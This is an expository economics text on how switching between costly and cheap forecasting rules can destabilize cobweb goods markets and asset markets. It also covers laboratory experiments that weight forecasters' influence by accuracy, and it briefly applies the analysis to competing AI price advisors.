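Switching can destabilize the market in this model only under two conditions. First, the market must be unstable when everyone uses the free forecast. This requires s/d to be above 1, meaning that producers respond more strongly to the expected price than consumers do to the actual one. If s/d is below 1, the price converges to the steady state for every β and C.

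Second, the perfect forecast must cost more than the other one. If both are free (C = 0), the perfect forecast earns at least as much in every period, so at least half of the producers use it after the first round of choices. Each period's price gap is then at most s/(2d + s) times the previous one in absolute terms, or 0.57 times in the example. The steady state is therefore globally stable, meaning that the price converges to it from any starting point, however high β is.

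Any positive cost C creates a finite threshold for β, but a small cost has little effect. Whether the steady state is stable depends only on the product βC, so lowering C from 1 to 0.01 raises the threshold from about 0.78 to about 78. The swings also shrink in proportion to the square root of C, because producers buy the perfect forecast after smaller errors. At C = 0.01 and β = 500, the market follows the same pattern as at C = 1 and β = 5, but with swings a tenth as large.

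The expensive forecast doesn't have to be perfect. *Rational Routes to Randomness* describes the mechanism more generally, as competition between a forecast that drives the price towards the steady state and one that drives it away. Forecasts based on a long memory can also stabilize the market. The mechanism doesn't depend on the exponential switching rule either. In *Chaos in the Cobweb Model with a New Learning Dynamic*, Waters (2008) used a different rule and found chaos over the same range of parameters, although that model also has steady states in which one forecast dominates. The choice of cheap forecast affects how the steady state loses stability. In *Stability and Cycles in a Cobweb Model with Heterogeneous Expectations*, Lasselle, Svizzero and Tisdell replaced the free forecast with one based on the last two prices, and found that stability could then be lost through a Hopf bifurcation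 as well as through period doubling.

A third forecast can change the result more. *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations* (Branch, 2002) adds an average of past prices that gives less weight to older ones. The average damps the swings because high and low prices partly cancel. If it is free and gives enough weight to older prices, it can stabilize a steady state that would otherwise be unstable. For example, if s/d is 1.5, a free average that gives the latest price less than half the weight keeps the steady state stable at every β. But if s/d is 2.7, as in Hommes's example, a free average can at best raise the threshold for β from 0.78 to about 1.67. And if the average costs more than using last period's price as the forecast, Branch shows that a high enough β makes the steady state unstable again.

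Switching can cause swings even when all forecasts are free. In *Does eductive stability imply evolutionary stability?*, Hommes and Wagener (2010) gave producers three free, fixed forecasts, one at the steady-state price, one above it and one below it. Even with s/d below 1, a stable steady state can coexist with a two-step cycle in which most producers alternate between the optimistic and the pessimistic forecast. As with the two fixed advisors earlier, the map is decreasing, so chaos is impossible. In *Rational expectations (may) lead to complex dynamics in a Muthian cobweb model*, Naimzada and Pireddu (2020) then offered producers a perfect forecast at a cost. The steady state became stable over a wider range of parameters, but chaos became possible at other parameter values. The effect of adding a better forecaster therefore depends on which other forecasts people can choose.

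### Would producers who look ahead avoid the swings?

Producers in the 1997 model choose between forecasts based on last period's profits. One objection is that they should notice the pattern and buy the perfect forecast before the next burst. Brock, Dindo and Hommes (2006), in *Adaptive rational equilibrium with forward looking agents*, tested this by letting producers choose based on the profits they expect next period.

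Looking ahead makes the price swings smaller, as the objection suggests, but the market still loses stability at the same threshold. The two forecasts agree at the steady state, so looking ahead gives producers no reason to pay for the better one there. Above the threshold, if producers know exactly what profit each choice will bring, the price always settles into a two-step cycle and there is no chaos. In the limit of infinite β, the gap between the highest and lowest possible prices is d/s times what it was with backward-looking producers, or 37% as large with Hommes's numbers. If the users of the free forecast instead estimate their profits from that forecast, chaos can return, but at higher values of β and with small swings.

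A regular two-step cycle is also easy to predict, since the price two periods ago is always the right forecast. Brock and colleagues simulated adding this rule to the market. When it cost something, but less than the perfect forecast, it replaced the perfect forecast almost completely and a smaller two-step cycle remained. When it was free, the market moved to a small three-step cycle. They then added free rules that copied the price from three, four and five periods earlier. The cycle grew longer and smaller with each addition until the price settled at the steady state, because together the free rules acted like an average of past prices.

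### A costly accurate AI advisor and a cheap one

Suppose an accurate AI advisor charges growers a subscription, while a cheap one mostly extrapolates from recent prices. Of everything in the model, the incentive to cancel carries over most directly to this case. Subscribers to the accurate advisor make the price steadier for everyone, including growers who don't pay, and in a steady market the cheap advisor has a good record. A grower who compares the two records after a calm year would see little reason to keep paying. The incentive comes from how growers compare costs and benefits, and doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine makes the forecast.

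Longer subscriptions would not remove the problem. If only some growers reconsidered each period, influence would shift more slowly, but the steady-state share of subscribers and the threshold would stay the same. A guaranteed minimum of subscribers would help. In Hommes's example, the price would converge if the accurate advisor always guided more than 31.5% of output. Large growers might provide some of this minimum without a rule, since a small improvement in accuracy is worth more to them while the subscription may cost the same. The model leaves this out because its producers are identical.

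Perfect foresight is harder to carry over to an AI advisor, because forecasting the price exactly requires knowing demand, supply and how many growers will follow each advisor. With Hommes's numbers, suppose the last price was 1 above the steady state. The next price will be 2.7 below the steady state if nobody buys the perfect forecast, about 0.57 below if half of the growers buy it, and at the steady state if everyone does. The correct forecast therefore depends on how many people receive it, as Palacio-Vera observed about public forecasts in general. The forecast also becomes less valuable as more growers buy it. It adds 9.2, 1.7 and 0.7 to a grower's profit in the three cases, so once everyone has it, it is worth less than its cost of 1.

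In practice, even an accurate advisor would make errors, perhaps large ones just when influence was shifting quickly. The cheap advisor might also be better than the model's free forecast. If it averaged past prices or recognized simple cycles at no extra cost, the results of Branch and of Brock and colleagues suggest it could remove much of the instability. The danger is greatest when the cheap advisor copies the latest price and the market overreacts to it.

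Stability also depends on the market itself. *Cobweb theory market stability and price expectations* recounts how critics of early cobweb models argued that storage, risk and links between markets might make real prices more stable. Traders who can store a good can buy it when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, which reduces price swings. The switching model also assumes that everyone can see the profits from each forecast, and that people choose between a costly and a free forecast as the exponential rule predicts, which experimenters later tested in the laboratory. Its feedback is negative, whereas the asset market to which Brock and Hommes applied the same switching rule in 1998 has positive feedback.

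## Can trend followers keep their influence in an asset market?

Friedman's claim that bad forecasters disappear depends on their losing money to better-informed traders. Speculators who misjudge an asset buy it when it is too expensive and sell it when it is too cheap. Better-informed traders take the other side, which pushes the price back towards its fundamental value. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis. According to *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, prices become accurate because they eventually reflect only the beliefs of the most accurate agent.

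If forecasters with poor track records lose influence, a market should get rid of trend followers, who expect a price that has moved away from its fundamental value to move further away. *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model* (Brock and Hommes, 1998) examines this by letting investors switch between forecasting rules according to how profitable the rules have been.

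### The model

Investors can hold a safe asset that pays interest r, or a risky one that pays an uncertain dividend. They agree on the expected dividend and so on the fundamental price, but disagree about how far the next price will be from it. Let xₜ be the price's distance from the fundamental price, fₕₜ advisor h's forecast of the next distance, nₕₜ that advisor's share of influence, and R = 1 + r. An investor who follows advisor h holds

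(fₕₜ − R × xₜ) / (aσ²)

shares, where a measures aversion to risk and σ² is the variance that investors expect in the asset's return. A negative number is a short sale, a bet that the asset will do worse than the safe one. The model has no outside supply of shares, so purchases and short sales must cancel, which gives

R × xₜ = Σₕ nₕₜ × fₕₜ

The positive-feedback laboratory market used this price rule with R = 1.05. Investors need the forecasts before they know xₜ, so the forecasts can use only earlier prices.

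One period later, apart from surprises in the dividend, advisor h's followers have earned

(xₜ₊₁ − R × xₜ) × (fₕₜ − R × xₜ) / (aσ²) − Cₕ

The first factor is the risky asset's return in excess of the safe one, the second divided by aσ² is the number of shares held, and Cₕ is the cost of the forecast. The exponential rule then sets each forecasting rule's influence from its latest profit. In Friedman's process, speculators lose influence because they have less money to trade with. Here wealth doesn't affect how much anyone trades, and a forecasting rule loses influence because investors abandon it.

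### Costly fundamentalists against free trend followers

In the simplest case there are two advisors. Fundamentalists forecast x = 0 and cost C per period, since somebody has to research what the asset is worth. Trend followers forecast g times the last observed distance and cost nothing. If n is the trend followers' share, the price rule becomes

xₜ = (g × n / R) × xₜ₋₁

*Complex Evolutionary Systems in Behavioral Finance* (Hommes and Wagener, 2008) simulates this market with g = 1.2, R = 1.1 and C = 1. With these numbers, Friedman is right about trading profits. Without outside shocks, fundamentalists earn more than trend followers in every period, before paying for their forecast. This is because an overpriced asset pays a low dividend relative to its price, so it matches the safe asset's return only if the overpricing grows by 10% per period. Even if everyone followed the trend, the overpricing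 would grow by a factor of only 1.2/1.1, or about 9.1% per period.

If the fundamental forecast were free, this would be enough to make the price converge to its fundamental value at any β. The trend followers' share would never exceed one half after the first round of choices, so each gap would be at most 55% of the previous one.

With a cost of 1, it is not enough. Near the fundamental price, both advisors' followers earn almost nothing from trading, so the fundamentalists are behind by the full cost. The trend followers' share is then

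n = 1 / (1 + exp(−βC))

The slope g × n / R reaches 1 when n = R/g, or 91.7%. Setting the two values of n equal gives

β = (1/C) × ln(R / (g − R)) = ln 11 ≈ 2.40

Hommes and Wagener read a value of about 2.37 from their diagram. If g were below R, even a market made up only of trend followers would return to the fundamental price, whatever the value of β.

At the threshold the market goes through a pitchfork bifurcation, and the price settles at one of two new steady states, above or below its fundamental value. If aσ² = 1, which only sets the scale of x, they lie 0.58 from the fundamental value when β = 2.5 and 1.29 from it when β = 3. The trend followers' share at both is always 91.7%, just enough to keep the mispricing constant. Before costs, they earn less than the fundamentalists in every period, but the difference is smaller than what the fundamentalists pay for their forecast. At β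 = 3, the trend followers earn 0.20 less before costs and 0.80 more after them.

These steady states also become unstable, through a Hopf bifurcation, when β reaches about 3.33. The price then cycles around one of them, at first taking about 16 steps per cycle. Small random shocks can move it from cycles above the fundamental price to cycles below it. The table shows one bubble at β = 4, without shocks, after three steps in which the price was 1 above the fundamental price.

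| Period | Distance from fundamental price | Fundamentalists' lead in trading profit, before their cost of 1 | Trend followers' share in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 97.1% |
| 5 | 1.37 | 0.06 | 97.7% |
| 10 | 1.87 | 0.14 | 96.9% |
| 14 | 2.25 | 0.34 | 93.3% |
| 15 | 2.29 | 0.49 | 88.6% |
| 16 | 2.22 | 0.82 | 66.8% |
| 17 | 1.62 | 2.27 | 0.6% |
| 18 | 0.01 | 4.71 | under 0.001% |
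| 19 | practically 0 | 0.02 | 98.0% |

The mispricing grows for 15 periods. As it does, the same percentage shortfall in return loses trend followers more money, so investors slowly abandon trend following. Once trend followers' share of investors falls below 91.7%, the price starts to drop. This makes short selling very profitable, and within two periods almost everyone is a fundamentalist. The price returns to its fundamental value and, as in the goods market, investors then stop paying for the better forecast.

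After this crash, the remaining gap is so small that the next bubble would take about 280 periods to reach a distance of 1. A shock of 0.01 would shorten that to under 70. Hommes and Wagener add tiny shocks to their simulations for this reason. They find numerical evidence of chaos at high β.

Trend followers survive in this case because good information costs money, which is also why the free forecast survived in the goods market. A defender of Friedman could reply that fundamentalists do earn more from trading, and that cheaper fundamental information would return the price to its fundamental value. The cases with free information test that reply.

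### Biased advisors survive even when good forecasts are free

Suppose the fundamental forecast is free and the other two advisors are an optimist, who always forecasts a price 0.2 above the fundamental value, and a pessimist, who always forecasts a price 0.2 below it. With R = 1.1 and aσ² = 1, Hommes finds that the price starts to cycle around its fundamental value when β reaches about 37.4.

The cycles arise because investors reward whoever was on the right side of the latest price move. If the price rises a little, the optimist's followers profit and the optimist gains influence, which pushes the price up again. When the rise slows, the overpriced asset starts to earn less than the safe one, the pessimist's followers profit, and the price turns. Near the fundamental price, this works out as

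R × xₜ = (βV / aσ²) × (xₜ₋₁ − R × xₜ₋₂)

where V is the average of the squared biases, here (0 + 0.04 + 0.04)/3 = 0.0267. Disturbances die out if βV/(aσ²) is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, so the threshold is β = 37.5, close to the value in Hommes's diagram. Higher values of β make the cycles larger but don't lead to chaos.

As β goes to infinity, the market approaches a four-period cycle, with the price about 0.18 above its fundamental value for two periods and 0.18 below it for the next two. Brock and Hommes proved that all three advisors earn the same average profit over this cycle. But in each period either the optimist or the pessimist earns the most, so investors who always choose the latest winner never follow the fundamentalist, whose advice is free.

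The four-advisor case adds extrapolation. One advisor is a fundamentalist, and the other three base their forecasts on the price's last distance from the fundamental price. Two of them forecast 0.9 times that distance, plus or minus 0.2, and the third forecasts 1.01 times it. The interest rate is 1% and all forecasts are free. Cycles begin at β = 50, and at β = 90.5 Hommes and Wagener find chaos, with the price alternating irregularly between calm periods near the fundamental price, rising trends and sudden crashes. The price often differs from the fundamental price, but its movements are still hard to predict. A method that looks for similar patterns in past returns forecasts returns well when there is no noise, but its forecasts quickly get worse as Hommes and Wagener add small shocks.

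In the long run, trend followers in this market lose wealth on average, while fundamentalists gain it. Hommes and Wagener found this by tracking the wealth of imaginary traders who never switch rules, in a version with noise and β = 180. Trend followers gain during bubbles but suffer huge losses in crashes, while fundamentalists lose a limited amount in bubbles and profit greatly from crashes. If influence depended on accumulated wealth, this result would support Friedman's argument.

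Hommes and Wagener point out that fundamentalists must first survive the bubble, and may not if they can't borrow enough to cover their losses. They also add a trader who follows whichever rule earned most last period, but returns to the fundamental forecast when the price is more than 0.5 from its fundamental value. This trader ends up richer than all the others, and price swings become somewhat smaller. Switching can be profitable, but only for someone who knows the fundamental price well and leaves the bubble in time.

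Other economists have questioned selection by wealth. Hommes and Wagener cite work by Blume and Easley in which traders with wrong beliefs can survive. *Bifurcation Routes to Volatility Clustering under Evolutionary Learning* (Gaunersdorfer, Hommes and Wagener, 2008) cites De Long and colleagues, who showed in 1990 that traders acting on noise may earn higher average returns than rational ones.

### Why the thresholds are not comparable

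The β thresholds of 2.40, 37.5 and 50 are not directly comparable, because β multiplies profits whose size differs between these cases. They therefore don't show that investors must react about 20 times as strongly to destabilize a market with free information. In the two-advisor case, as in the goods market, stability depends on the product βC, so the threshold would be 24 instead of 2.40 if C were 0.1.

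In the cases with biased advisors, the threshold depends on βV/(aσ²). It is 37.5 with biases of 0.2, but would be 0.375 with biases of 2 and 3,750 with biases of 0.02. The four-advisor case has a higher threshold than the three-advisor case only because two of its advisors are unbiased, which lowers V to 0.02. Adding an unbiased advisor therefore stabilizes the market a little, but so would reducing the existing advisors' biases.

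### Profit and accuracy can favour different advisors

In the four-period cycle, all advisors earn the same average profit, but the fundamentalist's average squared error is 0.033, compared with 0.073 for both the optimist and the pessimist. The fundamentalist forecasts better but earns no more because profit depends on the size of the bet as well as its direction.

For example, suppose the price is at its fundamental value, aσ² = 1, and the next distance is 1. An investor who followed a forecast of 1 bought one share and earned 1. An investor who followed a forecast of 5 bought five shares and earned 5, despite the much worse forecast. The second investor took far more risk, and Gaunersdorfer and colleagues subtract a charge for it. If z is the number of shares held, their measure of performance is

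profit − (aσ²/2) × z²

which gives 0.5 for the first investor and −7.5 for the second. Completing the square shows that this measure equals a term common to all advisors minus the squared forecast error divided by 2aσ². Risk-adjusted profit and squared error therefore rank advisors identically, provided that their forecasts cost the same and their followers have the same aversion to risk and expect the same variance. An intensity of choice β for risk-adjusted profit corresponds to β/(2aσ²) for squared errors. In the goods market no such adjustment was necessary, because producers' rising costs already penalized those who produced too much or too little.

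The choice of performance measure can change the kind of instability. The optimist, the pessimist and the fundamentalist produced a four-period cycle when influence followed raw profit. If influence follows the latest squared error instead, with β infinite, they can produce the lock-in described earlier, in which an advisor is accurate because people follow it. For example, if the price is 0.18 above its fundamental value, the optimist missed by 0.02 and the fundamentalist by 0.18, so everyone follows the optimist and the price stays where it is. If the price starts within 0.1 of its fundamental value, everyone follows the fundamentalist, and the price returns to that value and stays there.

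Rewarding accuracy doesn't eliminate trend followers. In the model that Gaunersdorfer and colleagues study, all forecasts are free and influence depends on squared forecast errors. Trend followers predict the next price by adding g times the latest price change to the last price. They lose influence as the price moves further from its fundamental value, which prevents bubbles from growing forever. The fundamental price is stable against small shocks at every β as long as g is below 2R. But when g is between 1 and 2, a stable cycle can also exist, so a large shock can start price swings that continue indefinitely.

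Hommes and Wagener note that real investors may measure performance mainly by realized profits or wealth, without adjusting for risk. An advisor could then attract followers by making extreme forecasts that happened to have the right sign.

### Does a longer track record help?

Investors in these examples look only at the latest profit, so an obvious remedy is to make them look further back. Hommes, Kiseleva and colleagues (2012) studied this in *Is more memory in evolutionary selection (de)stabilizing?* by giving each past profit w times the weight of the profit after it. At w = 0 only the latest profit counts, and as w approaches 1 the memory becomes very long. Investors can either add up the weighted profits to get a total, or multiply that total by 1 − w to get an average.

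The table gives the value of β at which the fundamental price loses stability in two markets. The first has a costly fundamentalist and a free trend follower, with the numbers used above. The second, from Hommes and colleagues, has three free advisors, who forecast 0, 1.2x − 0.2 and 0.9x + 0.2, where x is the last observed distance.

| w | Costly fundamentalist, summed profits | Costly fundamentalist, averaged profits | Free advisors, summed profits | Free advisors, averaged profits |
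|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 25.6 | 51.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 2.40 | 16.0 | 160 |

In the market with a costly fundamentalist, averaging past profits has no effect on the threshold. The cost is the same in every period, so near the fundamental price the fundamentalist's average profit is the same as its latest profit. Adding up profits instead makes the fundamentalist's record worse, because the costs accumulate while the forecast's benefit stays close to zero.

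With free advisors, averaging helps because the latest price move counts for less, so influence reacts to it more slowly. Summing lowers the threshold in this example because the advisors, on average, expect price moves to continue. If they expected price moves to reverse on average, a longer memory would stabilize the market under both methods.

The threshold only shows when swings begin. Hommes and colleagues simulated a market where the fundamentalist rule costs money to use and predicts that gaps between price and fundamental value will halve instead of disappearing. They found that longer memory made bubbles rarer but also longer and larger, whether investors summed or averaged past results. A plausible reason is that a rule with a long, good record keeps its followers after the first bad results.

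Other studies also have mixed results on whether longer memory stabilizes a market. Hommes and colleagues contrast LeBaron's simulations, in which investors with long memories reduced price swings, with a 1999 paper by Brock and Hommes, in which more memory could destabilize the market. *On the Role of Memory in an Asset Pricing Model* (Verbič, 2008) found that memory was stabilizing but didn't eliminate speculative traders, and that chaos seemed to require strong extrapolation. *More memory under evolutionary learning may lead to chaos* (Diks, Hommes and Zeppini, 2013) studied firms that choose between costly innovation and cheap imitation. More memory made price swings smaller but could also make them chaotic.

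Staggered updating, where only some investors reconsider their choice each period, has similar effects to averaging. Near the fundamental price, it gives the same equation for influence, so if half of the investors reconsidered each period, the threshold for the optimist, pessimist and fundamentalist would double from 37.5 to 75. But with a costly fundamentalist, the threshold stays the same, as it did with longer subscriptions in the goods market. *A Robust Rational Route to Randomness in a Simple Asset Pricing Model*, by Hommes, Huang and Wang, combines staggered updating with a dealer who moves the price in proportion to excess demand. In its model, the fundamental price still loses stability as β rises, and chaos follows at higher values.

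### How much depends on the modellers' choices?

One criticism is that the authors chose a handful of rules by hand, and these might happen to be the ones that cause instability. Brock, Hommes and Wagener answered it in 2005 by drawing a large number of rules at random. Hommes and Wagener explain that as the number of rules grows, the market's behaviour converges to that of a much simpler system, which depends only on the distribution of the rules. If the rules are constant biases with mean zero and variance V, the price follows the same equation that it follows near the fundamental price in the three-advisor case, with the same threshold, βV/(aσ²) = 1. If the rules also extrapolate from the last three prices, simulations of the simpler system show chaos at high β, and markets with many randomly drawn rules are then also chaotic with high probability.

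This shows that the result doesn't depend on three or four special advisors. It doesn't show that real forecasts are as diverse as those in the assumed distribution, which matters because diversity helps destabilize the market. The rules also never improve, so the earlier objection that real advisors learn applies here too.

A second criticism is that nobody observes β directly, and a modeller can raise it until the market becomes unstable. Hommes and colleagues call it "notoriously hard to estimate" and recommend standardizing the performance measure so that estimates from different markets can be compared. They admit it is unclear how to do this for profits, which can be positive or negative and arbitrarily large. Modellers can still identify which changes bring a market closer to instability, such as more costly information or more extreme advisors, but they need a measured β to tell whether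 a particular market has crossed the threshold. Researchers have since measured β in laboratory experiments.

Estimates from real markets are mixed. Hommes and Wagener report one by Boswijk and colleagues, who fitted a version with two free advisors to yearly data on the S&P 500 index of US shares from 1871 to 2003. The advisors predict the gap between the index's price–earnings ratio and a constant fundamental value. Fundamentalists expect the gap to shrink to 80% of its size in a year, and trend followers expect it to grow by 9.7%. The two coefficients clearly differ, and a statistical test rejects a model without switching. In the fitted model, trend following outperformed for six years in a row in the late 1990s and most investors adopted it. The share of fundamentalists rose again when the market began to fall in 2000.

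But the estimate of β is 7.54 with a standard error of 4.93, which is not significantly different from zero. Hommes and Wagener reply that this is common in such models, because even large changes in β alter the shares only a little, and that what matters is the clear difference between the two rules. Their reply supports the claim that there are two kinds of forecast better than the claim that past profit moves investors between them. It is also uncertain whether trend followers can drive the price further away on their own. To do so, they must expect the gap to grow by more than 7.4%, which is the return on the safe asset plus a risk premium, adjusted for earnings growth. The estimate of the growth they expect is 9.7%, which exceeds this threshold by less than half of the estimate's standard error.

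Taken at face value, the estimates also imply that the market is stable against small shocks. Without costs, each advisor has half of the influence when the price is near the fundamental value, but trend followers would need about 92% to make a gap between the price and that value grow. In this version, switching can amplify a bubble but needs outside news to start one. Hommes and Wagener interpret the 1990s this way, with optimism about the internet starting the bubble and switching amplifying it.

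Better methods of fitting the model may eventually narrow these uncertainties. In *Machine Learning—Assisted Calibration of Agent-Based Models*, Habtemariam and Lee (2026) used a fast machine-learning model to screen candidate parameter values and ran the full simulation for only the most promising half. On the Brock–Hommes model, their best combination of methods reduced the error in the recovered parameters by 20% and computing time by 32% compared with the best search without screening. The gain in accuracy applies only to that combination, and the two simplest screening models made accuracy significantly worse in one of the two search methods. They measured success by how closely they recovered reference parameter values for the model itself, so their results concern how well researchers could estimate β if the model were correct. Whether real investors switch in the way the model assumes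 remains open.

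## What happened in the laboratory when accurate forecasters gained influence?

Experimenters can study how shifting influence affects prices without knowing how real investors switch between forecasters, because a computer can shift the influence. Kopányi and colleagues did this in an asset market with positive feedback. When they gave accurate forecasters much more influence, the unstable markets fluctuated about twice as much as the unstable markets with equal influence. But unstable markets were no more common, and the comparison rests on only eight markets.

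### Markets where everyone has equal influence

In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants only forecast. A computer turns their forecasts into trades and a price, and participants earn more the closer their forecasts are to that price. Most of these experiments use the plain average of the forecasts, so in a group of six, each participant always has one-sixth of the influence, however accurate their forecasts are.

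The positive and negative price rules given earlier come from an experiment with 78 participants in 13 markets, described in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004). In the six markets with negative feedback, the early swings mostly died out before the tenth period, and the price then stayed very close to its fundamental value of 60. In the seven with positive feedback, participants' forecasts converged much sooner, in most groups after a single period. But they often converged on a price other than 60, and the price then swung slowly around 60.

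Participants earned close to the maximum under both rules. With positive feedback, they could forecast the price well without knowing what the asset was worth, because the price closely followed the average forecast.

Hommes (2010), in *The Heterogeneous Expectations Hypothesis*, attributes the difference between the two kinds of market to which forecasts they reward. Positive feedback rewards agreeing with the majority, as in the two-advisor example, so people follow others who are wrong about the asset's value. Under negative feedback, forecasters do better by disagreeing with the majority until the price has converged.

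But negative feedback does not always stabilize prices. Hommes also describes a goods market with two versions of the supply curve, where prices could only lie between 0 and 10. Near the equilibrium price, if all six participants raised their forecasts by 1, the price fell by about 0.9 in the first version and by nearly 8 in the second. In the first version, the price settled after about 10 periods. In the second, it was still fluctuating widely when the experiment ended after 50 periods, and participants still disagreed. The swings were irregular, unlike the two-step cycle that would arise if everyone predicted that the last price would repeat.

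Asset markets can be more turbulent when participants have to forecast two periods ahead. In one such experiment, which included computer traders that always expected the fundamental price, some markets converged slowly, some oscillated throughout, and others began with large swings that gradually shrank. *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2008) found bubbles in most of its markets, and trend chasing seemed to drive them. According to the review *Expectation formation in finance and macroeconomics* (2021), markets converge quickly under negative feedback and form bubbles under positive feedback across different group sizes and forecasting tasks.

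Kopányi and colleagues suspected that the market was unstable partly because people who were systematically wrong about the price had as much influence as everyone else. They thought giving more influence to the best forecasters might calm it.

### Making influence depend on accuracy

The researchers used the positive-feedback market with a fundamental price of 60 but changed how the computer averaged the forecasts. It now set each participant's influence with the exponential rule given earlier, using their average squared error over the last three periods. The researchers recruited 174 students at Colby College, Monash University and the University of California, Santa Cruz, and formed 29 markets of six, each of which ran for 50 periods.

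The experiment had three treatments: nine markets with fixed, equal influence (β = 0), ten with low sensitivity to accuracy (β = 0.1) and ten with high sensitivity (β = 5). If two advisors' average squared errors differ by 1, the worse advisor has about 90% of the better one's influence at β = 0.1, but only 0.7% of it at β = 5. The researchers chose these values by simulating markets with forecasting rules from an earlier experiment. At β = 0.1, influence differed moderately at first and then became more equal, while at β = 5 it varied a lot throughout.

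The instructions in the low- and high-sensitivity treatments explained that traders tend to follow advisors whose recent forecasts have been more accurate. Participants saw past prices, their own forecasts and their earnings, but not the formula, the other forecasts or their own influence. They were paid only for accuracy. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, and a forecast that missed by 7 or more earned nothing.

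Kopányi and colleagues predicted that the new rule would reduce volatility and mispricing in stable markets and increase both in unstable ones. Because forecasts help determine the price they predict, advisors who forecast 60 would gain influence when most forecasts are near 60. They would lose it when most are far above 60, which is when their influence is needed to bring the price back down.

### Calmer and wilder markets

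The table shows how much the price fluctuated in each market, measured by its standard deviation over periods 11 to 50. It excludes the first ten periods because participants were still learning.

| Treatment | Markets classed as stable | Markets classed as unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Equal influence (β = 0) | 0.87, 0.99, 2.65, 2.80, 2.82 | 3.38, 4.64, 5.01, 7.03 |
| Low sensitivity (β = 0.1) | 0.73, 0.88, 1.03, 2.34 | 2.93, 3.35, 4.54, 5.42, 20.14, 31.36 |
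| High sensitivity (β = 5) | 0.90, 0.92, 0.96, 1.25, 2.26, 2.75 | 8.33, 10.48, 12.55, 13.96 |

Across all markets, price dispersion did not differ significantly between the treatments. For example, comparing equal influence with high sensitivity gave a p-value of 0.435. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect.) Among the unstable markets, however, the average standard deviation was 5.01 with equal influence and 11.33 with high sensitivity (p = 0.018).

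Rewarding accuracy didn't significantly change price dispersion in stable markets, but it may have brought prices closer to the fundamental value of 60. The average gap from that value was about 3.0 price units (5.0%) with equal influence and 1.9 (3.2%) with low sensitivity. The p-value for this difference was 0.082, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that high sensitivity amplified price swings.

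Typing errors caused the two highest values in the table, so these values are misleading. In one of these low-sensitivity markets, the price seemed to be converging until period 36, when an advisor with relatively high influence entered a forecast of 602.8. The price jumped, and the advisor's influence fell to zero. Something similar happened in the other market. Without these two markets, the average standard deviation in the unstable low-sensitivity markets falls from 11.29 to 4.06, slightly below the average with equal influence. So there is no good evidence that mild rewards for accuracy destabilized the markets.

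Equal influence would not have prevented such accidents, because a participant with one-sixth of the influence who enters 602.8 instead of 60 still raises the price by about 86. High sensitivity can offer more protection if the person who makes the mistake has a poor record, but the same mistake by the leading advisor would be far worse. In one high-sensitivity market, a participant entered 583 in period 20, and the price didn't react because this participant had almost no influence at the time.

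### How convincing is the result?

The main difficulty is that Kopányi and colleagues sorted the markets after seeing how they turned out. They ranked the markets by three measures of price fluctuation, then inspected the price graphs to decide where the unstable ones began. The cutoff falls between a market with a standard deviation of 2.82 and one with 2.93. They then compared price dispersion within groups they had formed largely by dispersion.

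The exact position of the line between stable and unstable markets matters little. If we move it down to 2, the unstable markets average 4.05 with equal influence and 8.39 with high sensitivity, which is still about twice as high. A more basic problem is that the treatment may have affected which markets ended up in the unstable group. If high sensitivity calmed some markets that would otherwise have been moderately volatile, only the most volatile would remain in that group, and their average would be higher even if no market had become more volatile.

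The groups are also small. Each of the four unstable markets with equal influence fluctuated less than any of the four with high sensitivity. No clearer separation is possible with groups of this size, and if the treatment had no effect, a random division of the eight markets would produce it once in 70 times. But this was the only one of 24 comparisons of dispersion and mispricing with a p-value below 0.05, and the tests within the unstable group counted only differences in the predicted direction.

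We can avoid the sorting if we pool the markets with equal influence and those with high sensitivity. The four most volatile of these 19 markets all had high sensitivity. If influence made no difference, the chance of this would be about 5%. This is suggestive, but we chose to look at the top four after seeing the data. An experiment with many more groups, planned in advance to compare the most volatile markets, could settle the matter.

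*Can competition between forecasters stabilize asset prices in learning to forecast experiments?* (2019) differs from its 2018 working paper on mispricing. The published abstract reports that high sensitivity amplified both dispersion and mispricing in unstable markets. In the working paper, the average price gap in these markets was larger with high sensitivity, at about 17% of the fundamental price compared with 10%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.105). The abstract also reports somewhat lower dispersion in stable markets with low sensitivity, where the working paper found no significant effect. The effects have the same direction in both versions, but the evidence for more mispricing is weaker than the evidence for larger price swings.

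### Why high sensitivity might work both ways

The high-sensitivity markets were either fairly calm or very volatile. Six had a standard deviation of 2.75 or less, four had one of at least 8.33, and none were in between. Kopányi and colleagues noticed a similar pattern when they ranked all 29 markets, with the equal-influence markets mostly in the middle.

Self-produced accuracy could explain this. In these markets, people tended to forecast the last price plus some multiple θ of the latest price change. If everyone uses the same θ, price swings eventually die out when θ is below 1.05 and grow when it is above that. Hommes reports estimates of θ between 0.4 and 1.3 for trend followers in an earlier asset market.

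Suppose three advisors are weak trend followers with θ = 0.4 and three are strong trend followers with θ = 1.3. If all six have equal influence, the market behaves as if everyone used the average, 0.85, so swings die out. But if the strong trend followers have nearly all the influence, a price change of 1 near the fundamental price leads to a further change of about 1.24. Their forecast of 1.3 is almost exactly right, while the weak trend followers forecast 0.4 and miss by 0.84. If the weak trend followers have nearly all the influence, the next change is only about 0.38, so they are almost exactly right and the strong ones miss by 0.92.

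Each group therefore looks accurate when people follow it, as in the earlier example of two advisors with fixed forecasts. How much influence a group gains from this accuracy depends on β. When the strong trend followers dominate and the latest price change was 1, each weak trend follower's squared error is about 0.70 larger than each strong one's. If this difference persists over the three-period window, a weak trend follower keeps 93% of a strong one's influence at β = 0.1, but only 3% at β = 5. A low β therefore leaves the market close to its average way of forecasting, while a high β can let either group dominate.

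This lead may not last. When the price is far from 60, the price rule pulls it back a little each period, and eventually the trend turns. Strong trend followers then make large errors and can quickly lose their influence.

The experiment somewhat supports this explanation. In the unstable markets, participants extrapolated about equally in both cases, with an average estimated θ of 0.39 with equal influence and 0.37 with high sensitivity, yet prices fluctuated more than twice as much with high sensitivity. This suggests the difference came from who had influence rather than from how people forecast. But about a third of the estimated forecasting rules failed standard statistical checks, and an average over all six participants doesn't show how the most influential ones forecast.

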